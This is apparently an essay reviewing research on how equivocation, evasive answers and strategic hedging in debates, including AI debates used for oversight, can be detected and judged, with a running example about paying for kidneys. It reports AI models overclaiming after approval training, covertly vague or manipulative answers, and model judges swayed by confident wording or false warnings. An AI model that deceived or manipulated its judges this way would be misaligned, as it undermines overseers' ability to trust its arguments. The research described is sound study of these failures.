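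An answer to a modified question is harder to notice as an evasion than silence is. For example, a debater asked whether a kidney seller's consent is valid may explain at length why selling a kidney is unwise. The questioner can expose this by writing down the question the reply would fully answer and comparing it with the one she asked.

### Sorting replies by program

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a competition to build programs that classify evasive answers. The training and development data were 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Programs had to put each answer into one of three broad categories, one of nine narrower ones, or both. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes one of the entries and explains how the broad and narrow categories fit together. The last column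 gives invented replies to the question "Is a poor seller's consent invalid if nobody threatened him?"

| Broad category | Narrow category | Constructed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, it is invalid." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "I would cancel the operation." |
| Ambivalent | General | "Payment may raise concerns about consent." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "If he is starving, yes." |
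| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Consent matters, which is why hospitals should recruit unpaid donors." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Thousands of patients need a kidney." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I would rather not say." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "What do you mean by 'invalid'?" |

These categories don't correspond to the three reasons for qualifying a claim. "If he is starving, yes" limits the scope of the answer, which is often right in ethics, but it is labeled ambivalent here, as dodging is. "I don't know" may be an honest report of uncertainty. A program that learns these labels can find answers that leave the question open, but it can't identify the speaker's reason for doing so. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the labels as proof that a politician is dishonest.

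People don't always agree on the labels either. Three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs, and Thomas and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, between 0.65 and 0.71 for telling ambivalent replies from either clear kind, and 0.43 for telling general replies from implicit ones. That last distinction is important for a judge because an implicit reply commits the speaker to something he hasn't quite said, whereas a general reply may commit him to nothing.

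The competition scored programs by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for each category, because the categories differ so much in size. According to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), 59% of the training answers were ambivalent, 31% were clear replies and 10% were clear non-replies. A program that called every answer ambivalent would be right 59% of the time on those data, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.25.

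On 237 new pairs, the best program scored 0.89 for the three broad categories. The median score of the 41 entries was 0.72, according to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes the third-placed system. The first stage of that system identified 75% of the ambivalent answers, and 85% of the answers it labeled ambivalent were labeled correctly. For the nine narrow categories, the best score was 0.68, the same as the organizers' baseline.

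The scoring was also lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label. Even so, the results are good enough for a program to make a useful first pass through a long debate and pick out replies that a person should reread. The winning team predicted the narrow categories first and then looked up which broad category each belonged to. Human judges may also benefit from starting with the narrow categories, because "he turned to unpaid donors" is easier to check than "he was unclear".

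It is unclear whether any of this carries over to moral argument by language models. The programs were trained on transcripts of four presidents, and Thomas and colleagues doubt that they would work as well even on press briefings or parliamentary debates.

### Models that decide too readily

Models seem to hedge less than humans do when they have to pick from a list of options. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models and people a choice between two patients who needed the same donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one version, respondents could also choose to flip a coin.

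People chose the coin fairly often across the 14 cases, and the models very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models did, but still much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues tried four other wordings of the undecided option, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose it. When there was no undecided option, 17.3% of human choices went against the majority's preferred patient, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of choices by eight models.

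These models date from 2025 or earlier, and choosing from a list is very different from writing an argument. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that a model might answer a multiple-choice question firmly but answer the same question vaguely in a debate. If it does, the questioner has good reason to ask whether the vague answer reflects real uncertainty.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open-weight models on the decisions of 132 people, with the coin flip as an option. Before training, none of the four ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but in over 60% of those cases the person whose answer they were predicting had made a choice instead of flipping it. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped the coin.

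The models may have learned to sound undecided without learning when to be, but one person's coin flip in a close case is hard for any model to predict. A small conventional neural network fitted to the same data predicted 66.6% of the decisions, barely more than the best language model's 65.8%. The study does show that a model can learn to express indecision about as often as people do but in different cases, so a judge can't tell whether a hedge is sincere from how often the model hedges.

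### Training on human approval

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. This may encourage vague wording, because a vague answer gives people little to object to. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some relevant evidence. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. One form it studies is weasel words, phrases such as "many experts say" or "it could be argued" that avoid a firm statement.

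Liang and colleagues report that RLHF made bullshit more common overall, and that weasel words were its main form in answers about politics. The second finding doesn't show that RLHF caused the weasel words, since models also learn from the political prose that people write.

Their clearest figures on training concern the opposite fault, leaving out an honest qualification. In a simulated shop, a model advised a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. When Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, it said so 62.3% of the time before RLHF, which trains for approval, and 9.7% of the time afterwards. The share of cases in which it claimed the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

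The two findings are compatible if approval rewards whatever the audience likes to hear. Shoppers want good news, while people with opposed political views may all accept a sentence with very little content. If this guess is right, a debater trained to please judges could learn to overclaim for some of them and hedge for others.

The labels are also unreliable. In the human studies Liang and colleagues ran to check their AI judge, people agreed on what counted as bullshit little more than chance would predict, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, but that verdict means little when agreement is so low. Asking what a claim excludes has an advantage here, because two people who disagree about whether a phrase is a weasel word may still agree that nothing could refute the sentence.

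The Bullshit Index, another of their measures, could help with hedges. It compares a model's claims with its own estimates of what is true. The index equals 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question and whether it asserts that statement to the user. An index near 1 means that the model's assertions are almost uncorrelated with its estimates.

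A researcher could test hedges in a similar way, by checking whether a model hedges most on statements it gives a probability near 50%. If it hedges just as often at 95% as at 55%, its hedges don't reflect uncertainty. The method is more reliable for factual claims, such as how many sellers regret the operation, than for the moral claim that their consent was invalid. For the moral claim, the multiple-choice probability may depend on how the researcher phrased the question, and the model may have no settled view for a hedge to express.

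## How well automated detectors work

The checks described so far are too slow to use on every sentence in hundreds of debates, because a questioner has to list the senses of a word, keep a record and ask many copies of a model the same question. A program that flagged suspicious passages would help her decide where to look first. Some programs already help by finding contradictions or sorting evasive replies. Others try to detect fallacies or deliberate vagueness directly, often by using a language model to label a passage.

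### What a detector receives

A detector given a single sentence can pick out hedges such as "may" and "some argue", but it can't find an equivocation, because one sentence doesn't show which sense of a word the rest of the argument depends on.

A detector that receives a whole argument can compare its premises, but on Stoneham's account it also needs the speaker's reasons for each premise. If a debater states only the two premises of the kidney argument, neither a program nor a person can tell whether he has equivocated.

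A motte-and-bailey shift takes at least three turns: the strong claim, the retreat and the return. On its own, the retreat is a clear and true sentence and the return is just a bold claim, so a detector that receives one turn at a time should flag neither. A more capable model would do no better with the same input, because a detector needs the whole dialogue to find the shift.

The fallacy datasets below label single arguments, posts or brief exchanges, so their scores say nothing about retreats across a long debate.

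### Equivocation in recent benchmarks

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents LoFa, a benchmark of 19,492 fallacious arguments about 1,952 factual questions. About a tenth of the arguments are equivocations. LoFa tests whether a fallacy persuades a model, not whether the model can spot one. The model must first answer a question correctly and then not accept a wrong answer stated without an argument. It then receives up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all using the same fallacy, and answers the question again after each. The score is the share of these trials in which the model hasn't switched to a wrong answer after the third argument.

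| Model | Resisted equivocation | Average over ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 60% |

Equivocation was the most effective fallacy against all three Llama models. Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better on average, but the 70B model did worse than the 8B model against equivocation. All six models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the size of the gap between equivocation and the other fallacies.

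In one of the printed conversations, the persuader argued that Brazil, not Qatar, hosted the 2022 World Cup, because Brazil supplied the football culture. Llama-70B drew the right distinction, suggesting that Brazil be called the "cultural host" and Qatar the "official host". After one more argument, it conceded that Brazil was hosting "in a sense" and chose Brazil when asked again. A model that can name two senses of a word may therefore still be a poor judge of an argument that mixes them.

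The scores also depend on which model wrote the arguments. On one of the four question sets, GPT-4 resisted equivocation 65% of the time when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them and 79% when GPT-4 did. A debater more skilful than either might mislead GPT-4 more often.

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) tests detection itself, using LOGIC, a 2022 dataset of 2,449 short examples from quizzes and other teaching material, each labelled with one of 13 kinds of fallacy. One language model explained why each training example was fallacious. Another extracted recurring patterns from the examples and explanations, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." The classifying model then received these patterns with each new argument. The patterns raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 61.7% to 72.2%, and adding similar examples with explanations raised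 it to 74.2%.

Equivocation seems to have benefited least. Papadopulos and colleagues give no separate score for it, but they report that one model, gpt-4.1-mini, missed it entirely. Accuracy averaged about 22% lower on fallacies that depend on meaning and context, including equivocation, than on those with a clearer structure. A likely reason is that the patterns replace content words with placeholders. If "coerce" becomes X, the kidney argument reads "Payment Xes poor sellers, and Xed consent is invalid, so their consent is invalid". This looks sound because X stands for both senses of "coerce".

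Every passage in LOGIC contains a fallacy, so the test can't show how often a detector would flag a sound argument as fallacious. Papadopulos and colleagues also tested on a set of Reddit comments that has a "no fallacy" label, but they kept only the classes it shares with LOGIC, and equivocation isn't one of them.

Even experts disagree about where these faults occur. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) presents FAINA, a dataset of 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts spent about 380 hours marking the stretches of text that contained any of 20 fallacies. After each round they discussed their differences and corrected slips, but kept disagreements where both readings were reasonable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.54 across all labels but 0.37 for "vagueness",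 the label that includes shifts of meaning. Only cherry picking had lower agreement.

A detector scored against only one of these experts would be marked wrong whenever the two disagreed and it matched the other. Ramponi and colleagues therefore scored detectors against both. They found that classifiers trained for the task were strong baselines, while language models given no examples were far from satisfactory.

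### What the labels cover

The usefulness of a score for "equivocation" depends on which examples carry the label. LoFa's criteria require an argument to exploit a word with several meanings "to draw a false link between unrelated concepts". Its examples are "light" (weight or vision) and "law" (legislation or physics). Threats and a lack of alternatives are related concepts, so the criteria, taken literally, would exclude the kidney argument.

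LoFa's printed arguments are closer to moral ones than its criteria suggest. In one set, the conclusion is that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, because "true abundance" means standing alone or holding up the structure. This resembles the claim that "true" coercion includes every pressure of poverty. But the arguments tend to contain descriptions of their own shifts in meaning. One of the World Cup arguments contains the words "This equivocation redefines 'host'", and another contains the phrase "semantic pivot" as a description of its own reasoning. A detector could classify both correctly from these labels without comparing any senses, and a real debater would not supply them.

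A language model checked LoFa's labels by choosing the best fit from the ten fallacies, with no "none of these" option. Shen and colleagues report that the model agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the arguments resemble equivocation more than the other nine fallacies, but it doesn't show that the model could tell an equivocation from a sound argument containing an ambiguous word, such as the one about bats that fly.

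FAINA has the opposite problem, because its "Vagueness" label is too broad. It covers ambiguous words that change meaning during an argument, which is equivocation, and words that the writer leaves vague, which may be hedging or ordinary imprecision. The experts applied the label 1,338 times, about 12% of all their annotations. A detector could score well on it by finding vague phrases while missing every shift in meaning.

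None of these results measure how well a detector would handle moral words such as "harm", "coercion" or "dignity". Shen and colleagues deliberately left out moral questions so that any change of answer would be a plain error rather than a change of opinion. FAINA's posts on migration and public health probably contain moral words, but Ramponi and colleagues report results by fallacy, not by word.

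An argument about dignity shows what such a test would involve. Suppose a debater argues that people lose their dignity when they sell a kidney, that the law must protect everyone's dignity, and that the law must therefore forbid the sale. If "dignity" means the worth that every person has, the second premise is easy to accept, but the first is false, because no sale can remove that worth. If it means freedom from humiliation, the first premise may be true of some sellers, but few people think the law must prevent every humiliation.

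A useful benchmark would pair this argument with one that keeps to the second sense and openly defends the claim that this particular humiliation should be illegal. The detector should flag the first argument and pass the second, even if the second defends its claim weakly. People with different views about organ sales should write and label the pairs. Otherwise the detector might learn to flag conclusions its authors dislike.

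### Detecting strategic vagueness

The most detailed figures on hedging come from *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), a paper from the CISPA research centre in Germany. The researchers tested detectors on ten "hidden intentions", their term for covert ways a model's answer can steer its reader. One is strategic vagueness, which they define by weasel words, excessive hedging and "equivocation". They use "equivocation" for remarks like "many factors could be involved", so the category is close to strategic hedging and doesn't cover using a word in two senses.

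The test set has about 400 questions and answers for each category, half showing the behaviour and half not. The researchers produced the answers themselves, so they knew the intended label of each. The vague answers were all about AI or exercise. Three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the study, read 40 of the vagueness items without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the label every time, but their agreement with one another was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59, the second lowest of the ten categories. The paper gives the match a margin of error of zero, an artefact of its formula. Even with 40 matches out of 40, about 7% of the labels could be wrong.

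Srivastav and colleagues first tried static classifiers, which turn each question and answer into a list of numbers and learn to separate manipulative answers from plain ones. These did very well on new answers about the subject they were trained on, but when the same behaviour appeared in answers about another subject, their F1 scores fell below 0.15 for several categories. They also flagged plain answers that resembled the manipulative ones in wording or subject. A classifier trained on evasive answers about kidney sales might therefore be useless for detecting evasive answers about euthanasia.

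They then used language models as detectors, with three kinds of instruction. The model received either a definition of the one behaviour to look for, all ten definitions at once, or only a general request to look for manipulation. The table gives the share of vague answers that each model caught, then the share of plain answers that it wrongly flagged.

| Model | Definition of vagueness | All ten definitions | General request |
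|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 88% caught, 0.5% wrongly flagged | Not tested | 88%, 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77%, 0.5% | 59%, 8% | 4%, 1.5% |
| o3 | 49%, 0% | 25%, 4% | 0%, 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47%, 0% | 3%, 2% | 0.5%, 0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99%, 90% | Not tested | 99%, 96% |

GPT-4.1 caught most of the vague answers when given the definition and almost none without it. Claude Opus 4 caught the same share either way, but without the definition it also flagged more than a quarter of the plain answers. Srivastav and colleagues note that some of those plain answers may have had a different fault. The share of vague answers caught means little by itself, because a model can catch them by flagging nearly every answer, as Gemma3-12B did.

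Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the vague answers even when given the definition, and o3, which reasons before it answers, did about as badly. Neither is among the strongest models today, but their results are a good reason to test a new model before assuming it has improved. A questioner who uses a model as a detector should define one fault and ask only about that.

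Moral questions would probably be harder. Srivastav and colleagues also collected examples from publicly available models, including an answer about capital punishment. The model gave several sentences beginning "some studies suggest" and took no position, which the researchers classified as strategic vagueness. Perhaps it was, but the evidence on deterrence is disputed and informed people disagree about the ethics, so an honest writer might produce something similar. To tell the difference, the questioner would have to ask what the answer rules out, and a test of single answers doesn't allow follow-up questions.

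Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that, outside their test set, nobody has settled what an answer free of manipulation should look like. They describe their conditions as a best case, with overt behaviour, clear definitions and a single turn.

### From error rates to precision

In the CISPA test set, half of the answers had the fault. In real use the share may be much smaller, and this changes what an alarm is worth. Three quantities determine a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

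- *p*, the prevalence, or share of all passages that contain the fault;
- *s*, the sensitivity, or share of faulty passages that the detector flags;
- *f*, the false-positive rate, or share of sound passages that it flags.

Out of N passages, pN are faulty, and the detector flags spN of them. The other (1 − p)N are sound, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms, N cancels:

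precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages (1%) contain an equivocation, and a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound passages, so only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, a precision of about 15%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 10 sound passages, and its precision is about 90%.

Higher sensitivity would barely improve the first detector's precision, which would still be only 17% if it caught all 100 faulty passages. At this prevalence, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.9% for more than half of its alarms to be correct.

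| Prevalence | Precision if 5% of sound passages are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

Srivastav and colleagues use the same formula and find that precision falls as prevalence falls for every category they tested. Their best result for vagueness looks much better than the 5% example. Given the definition, Claude Opus 4 caught 88% of the vague answers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the plain ones. At 1% prevalence, those rates give a precision of about 65%.

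But that 0.5% false-positive rate comes from a single false alarm among about 205 plain answers. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.7%, so the detector's precision could be anywhere from 99% down to 25%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 sound passages with no false alarms. Those passages should also come from moral arguments, because plain answers about other subjects may contain very few honest hedges.

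The 1% prevalence is only an illustration, and no published figure seems to exist for moral debates. Debaters who are rewarded for winning might equivocate far more often. At a prevalence of 30%, even the detector with the 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 89%. To estimate how often an alarm is correct in a particular kind of debate, a good first step is to have people read a random sample of passages and count the faults.

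### Suggesting questions and imposing penalties

These figures support using a detector to suggest questions to a person. In the example with the 5% false-positive rate, that person would read 585 passages instead of 10,000 and still see 90 of the 100 equivocations. Most of the alarms would be false, but each false alarm would lead only to a short exchange. If the suggested question quotes both premises and asks whether "coerces" means the same in each, an honest debater can answer in a sentence.

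The detector should also offer a person several possibilities instead of acting on its first choice, because the person can quickly reject the wrong ones. When Papadopulos and colleagues asked o4-mini for the five patterns that best fitted each argument in LOGIC, its first choice belonged to the right fallacy 66.7% of the time, and at least one of the five did 88.5% of the time.

At a precision of 15%, 85% of automatic penalties would fall on sound passages. False alarms also accumulate over a debate. Suppose an honest debater produces 40 sound passages and the detector wrongly flags 5% of such passages. If its errors are independent, it will flag two of his passages on average, and he has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that a flagged debater loses would therefore defeat most honest debaters. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 4%, but none of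 these studies has shown that a detector reaches that rate on moral argument.

Running a second detector on the flagged passages would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, for a precision of 77%. The mistakes of two language models are unlikely to be that unrelated, since both could easily flag the same honest but unusual hedge.

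Penalties would also change how debaters write. If a detector reacts to words like "may" and "some", a debater can avoid the penalty by dropping qualifications he ought to keep. He could still make motte-and-bailey shifts, because both the motte and the bailey can be stated without those words.

A judge shouldn't assume a passage is sound just because the detector didn't flag it. When GPT-5.4 had the definition of vagueness, it never wrongly flagged a plain answer, but it missed more than half of the vague ones.

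Researchers may also want to count alarms in order to compare how often different models equivocate. This is possible in principle, because someone who knows both error rates can work backwards from the share of passages flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the detector flagged 5.85% of the passages, so the estimated prevalence is 0.85 / 85, or 1%. But if the false-positive rate was really 4%, one percentage point lower than assumed, the same 585 alarms would raise the estimate to about 2.2%. A small difference between two models could therefore easily come from errors in the detector.

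## What judges notice and what a detected shift proves

Pointing out a shift helps only if the judge recognizes the fault and draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers don't seem to have tested this for equivocation in moral argument. The closest evidence comes from debates about detective stories, which have a definite culprit, so researchers can check the judges' verdicts.

### Manipulated debates about detective stories

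For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a team at Brown University generated 68 debates about four stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were plain. In the other 64, one side used a rhetorical technique: building its case around the facts it had stated first (anchoring), writing at unnecessary length, using jargon, or arguing fallaciously. The side that was right used these techniques as often as the side that was wrong. Each of 369 participants read one debate without seeing the story, chose a side, and earned a bonus if that side had accused the real culprit.

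Participants chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. The average shift towards the side using a technique is half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 76 participants read a debate containing fallacies. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points (interval −3.9 to 18.0), so the study can't show that they had any effect. It can't show an effect for any of the other techniques individually either.

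The seven fallacies were hasty generalization, straw man, false dilemma, inferring a cause from the order of events, judging a claim by its origin, equating a minor wrong with a serious one, and begging the question. Equivocation was not among them, and none of the debates was about a moral question. The team kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none of them the other way, so the effect may be smaller in unselected debates.

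A more important limit here is that no opponent ever responded to the fallacies, because the team added a technique to one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. So the study measures how well people cope with manipulation unaided, but it doesn't show whether they would have done better if an opponent had quoted and explained the fallacy.

### What the participants noticed

After participants chose a side, the team asked whether they had noticed any biased arguing. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55.2% reported at least some, but so did 48.6% of those who read a plain one. If half of all debates were manipulated, a report of bias would be right only about 53% of the time. The manipulated side was named by 29.6%, and the technique by 11.1%. For fallacies, the figures were 23.7% and 7.9%.

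The figures for naming the technique may understate how often participants recognized it. To identify a fallacy, they had to pick the description "Uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern." Someone who had spotted a false dilemma might not have recognized it in those words.

Participants who named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but they named the side after giving their verdicts, and people may be readier to find fault with a side they have already rejected. Their verdicts were not noticeably more accurate (52.3% correct, compared with 51.2%). This isn't surprising, since the manipulated side was right in half of the debates, so a judge who voted against every debater caught making a bad argument would often reject the correct answer.

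Nine participants explained their verdict by pointing to a contradiction in a story or in someone's testimony, and all nine chose the real culprit. This is mildly encouraging for methods that compare statements with each other, but all nine had read about the same story, the one participants found easiest.

Other evidence suggests that reading a debate can correct people's mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters had to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, a rule meant to stop them from exploiting ambiguous language. The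 experiment is worth repeating without that rule to find out how much of the human improvement remains when debaters are free to shift.

### Confident and hedged answers

Judges also respond to how confident a debater sounds, which can hurt a debater who hedges honestly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without otherwise changing them. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases but only 47.8% with them, even though the model judges had a reference answer to compare. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

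In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one sounded more certain than the better one. This reversed 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 68.4% of those made by Prometheus-7B, a small model trained as a judge. Some of these reversals would probably have happened anyway. Across all twelve biases tested, Claude changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to right ones.

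The instructions given to a model judge also affect how much assertive wording sways it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive moved the probability of a verdict by 0.08 to 0.14 under the most vulnerable of three procedures, and by at most 0.02 under the least vulnerable.

Confident wording can also sway people when they can't check the answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that participants relied too heavily on confidently worded answers in every language it tested. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than language models did, and the paper suggests that the models' confident style may help explain their success. According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), confident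 speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, whereas trust in hedged statements is more resilient. In a moral debate without an answer key, however, a confident speaker's error may never be exposed.

Well-placed hedges can help people. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), when only an AI's wrong answers were hedged, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of the answers it hedged were wrong. People's acceptance of the correct answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this version were not statistically significant. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that one way of displaying uncertainty also discouraged checking, as people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches.

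These experiments mostly changed how sure the AI sounded rather than what it claimed. An AI can sound unsure and still answer the question, as in "I'm not sure, but the seller's consent is invalid." An empty claim, such as "payment may raise concerns about consent," leaves the question unanswered. The results are therefore better evidence about the risk to honest debaters than about whether judges can recognize an empty claim.

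That risk grows if a judge's verdicts are used for training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model wrote moral arguments, judged them against each other and learned from its own verdicts. Its answers came to include fewer caveats and more statements about what people are obliged to do. The paper concludes that consistency "can be optimized without improving the moral judgment it is meant to signal," so a debater who never hedges or shifts may still be wrong.

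### What follows from a proven shift

If the judge notices that "coerce" changes meaning in the argument against paying for kidneys, the judge has found that the argument doesn't support its conclusion that poor sellers' consent is invalid. The conclusion may still be true for another reason. For instance, buyers may be taking advantage of the sellers.

The opposing argument has the same fault, because it shifts between two senses of "free". A judge who took the first argument's failure as proof that the consent is valid would have to take the second argument's failure as proof that it is invalid.

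The judge can still decide the debate without either argument. Ordinary buyers threaten nobody and the poorest sellers have no acceptable alternative, but neither fact settles whether the sellers' consent is valid. The win should go to whoever argues better about whether paying someone with no acceptable alternative takes advantage of them, and whether that would make their consent invalid.

If neither debater gets that far, the judge should call the question of consent undecided, unless the two sides agreed on a presumption at the start. If they agreed, for example, that an adult's consent counts as valid until someone gives a good reason against it, the debater defending payment wins this point because of the presumption, not her argument about free choice.

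A shift could still be weak evidence about who is right, since people with good arguments have less need to use bad ones. Suppose that debaters equivocate in 40% of debates when defending the wrong answer and in 20% when defending the right one. A judge who starts at 50% and learns that one debater equivocated should lower the probability that this debater is right to 33%. If the judge then learns that the other debater equivocated too, the probability returns to 50%. In the Brown study, a debater's use of a technique was no evidence of who was right, because the team had assigned the techniques equally to both sides. Nobody knows the real rates for moral debates, so it seems safer for a judge to ignore this kind of evidence.

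The judge also has to decide how much of the debater's case depends on the failed argument. If the debater said that a court should treat the consent form as void because the consent is invalid, he loses that claim too. An argument that payment would reduce unpaid donation doesn't depend on "coerce", so it deserves the same weight as before. He can also keep the premise that poor sellers lack acceptable alternatives, and use it to argue that clinics should offer them independent advice.

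### False charges

If judges penalize shifts, debaters have a reason to allege them. Judges may be receptive, since nearly half of the Brown participants who read a plain debate reported some bias in it. An accusation can also override what a judge has seen. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge that confirmed all 200 rows of a database transfer had arrived, but still failed the work because it deferred to a false warning that it took to be expert opinion. Another judge that received no warning passed the same work.

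A judge can wrongly accuse a careful debater of evasion. Suppose she says she can't tell whether payment coerces the poorest sellers, and names the fact she would need to know. The instructions for a model judge in *Jagged Judges* (2026) count an answer as hedged if it includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, so hers would count. That label may be useful for research, but a judge who treats "hedged" as "evasive" will penalize her for admitting what she doesn't know.

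Conditional answers can be misunderstood in the same way. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) considers whether a company should put profit or its employees' well-being first. The answer depends on how much weight each deserves, which the question leaves open, so a conditional answer may be a way to stay correct rather than an evasion. Before accepting a charge of evasion, the judge should ask the accuser which question the debater failed to answer, and whether the debater could have answered it without assuming something in dispute.

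An opponent can also demand a definition of "coerce", then of "threat", then of "acceptable", and call any refusal evasive. Under van Laar's test of relevance, the debater may decline to draw any distinction that the opponent can't show to matter.

A third kind of false charge attributes a bailey that nobody asserted. Suppose a debater has said only that poverty puts people under pressure and that clinics should therefore offer sellers independent advice. His opponent calls this a motte and says he really believes that payment coerces the poor. Unless she can quote him saying so, or quote a conclusion of his that requires it, she is attacking a straw man. This mistake is easy to make because a modest claim looks the same whether the speaker is retreating from a bolder one or never meant anything more.

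### A rule for judges

Judges could use the following rule, which is a proposal that nobody has tested:

1. Whoever alleges a shift quotes both passages in the debater's exact words.
2. The accuser states the two senses of the word, or the two claims, and explains why the argument needs them to be the same.
3. The debater replies. He may choose one sense and restate his argument, offer a reading that the accuser missed, withdraw a claim, or show that the difference doesn't matter.
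4. If the charge survives, the judge discounts whatever depended on the shift and nothing else.

To point out a hedge, the accuser can quote the debater's weak claim and the conclusion that needs a stronger claim. If the debater draws no such conclusion, the accuser can quote the question and the answer that doesn't address it.

In the kidney debate, the accuser quotes "Payment for a kidney coerces poor sellers" and "Coerced consent is invalid". She points out that the debater supported the first with facts about poverty and the second with cases of robbery at gunpoint. He may reply that by "coerce" he means "leave no acceptable alternative" in both sentences. If he does, the judge sets the charge aside and considers whether the restated argument holds up against the surgery case. If he has no adequate reply, the judge discounts the argument and his claim about the consent form, but not his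 point about unpaid donation. The judge should then check the argument about free choice in the same way, even if nobody has complained about it.

The judge should ignore an accusation if the accuser can't produce the quotations to support it. A further penalty for a first mistake seems unwise, since it would discourage questioners from raising honest doubts.

The rule deters shifts only weakly, because a debater who is caught can restate his argument and carry on, losing little more than a turn. The judge could refuse a second restatement to a debater who repeats the same shift, but that wouldn't stop him from trying a new one each time. Harsher rules would deter more shifts, but they would also punish people who equivocate by accident.

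Researchers could test the rule without knowing the right answers to moral questions, because they would know where they had planted the shifts. They could write moral debates in pairs, identical except that a debater equivocates in one version and uses the key term in a single sense in the other. In half the copies of each version, the opponent would allege a shift, so some of the charges would be false. Some judges would follow the rule and others would decide who argued better. The rule works if the judges who use it discount the equivocal argument more often than the other judges do, don't penalize the falsely accused debater, and give the unrelated arguments their usual weight.

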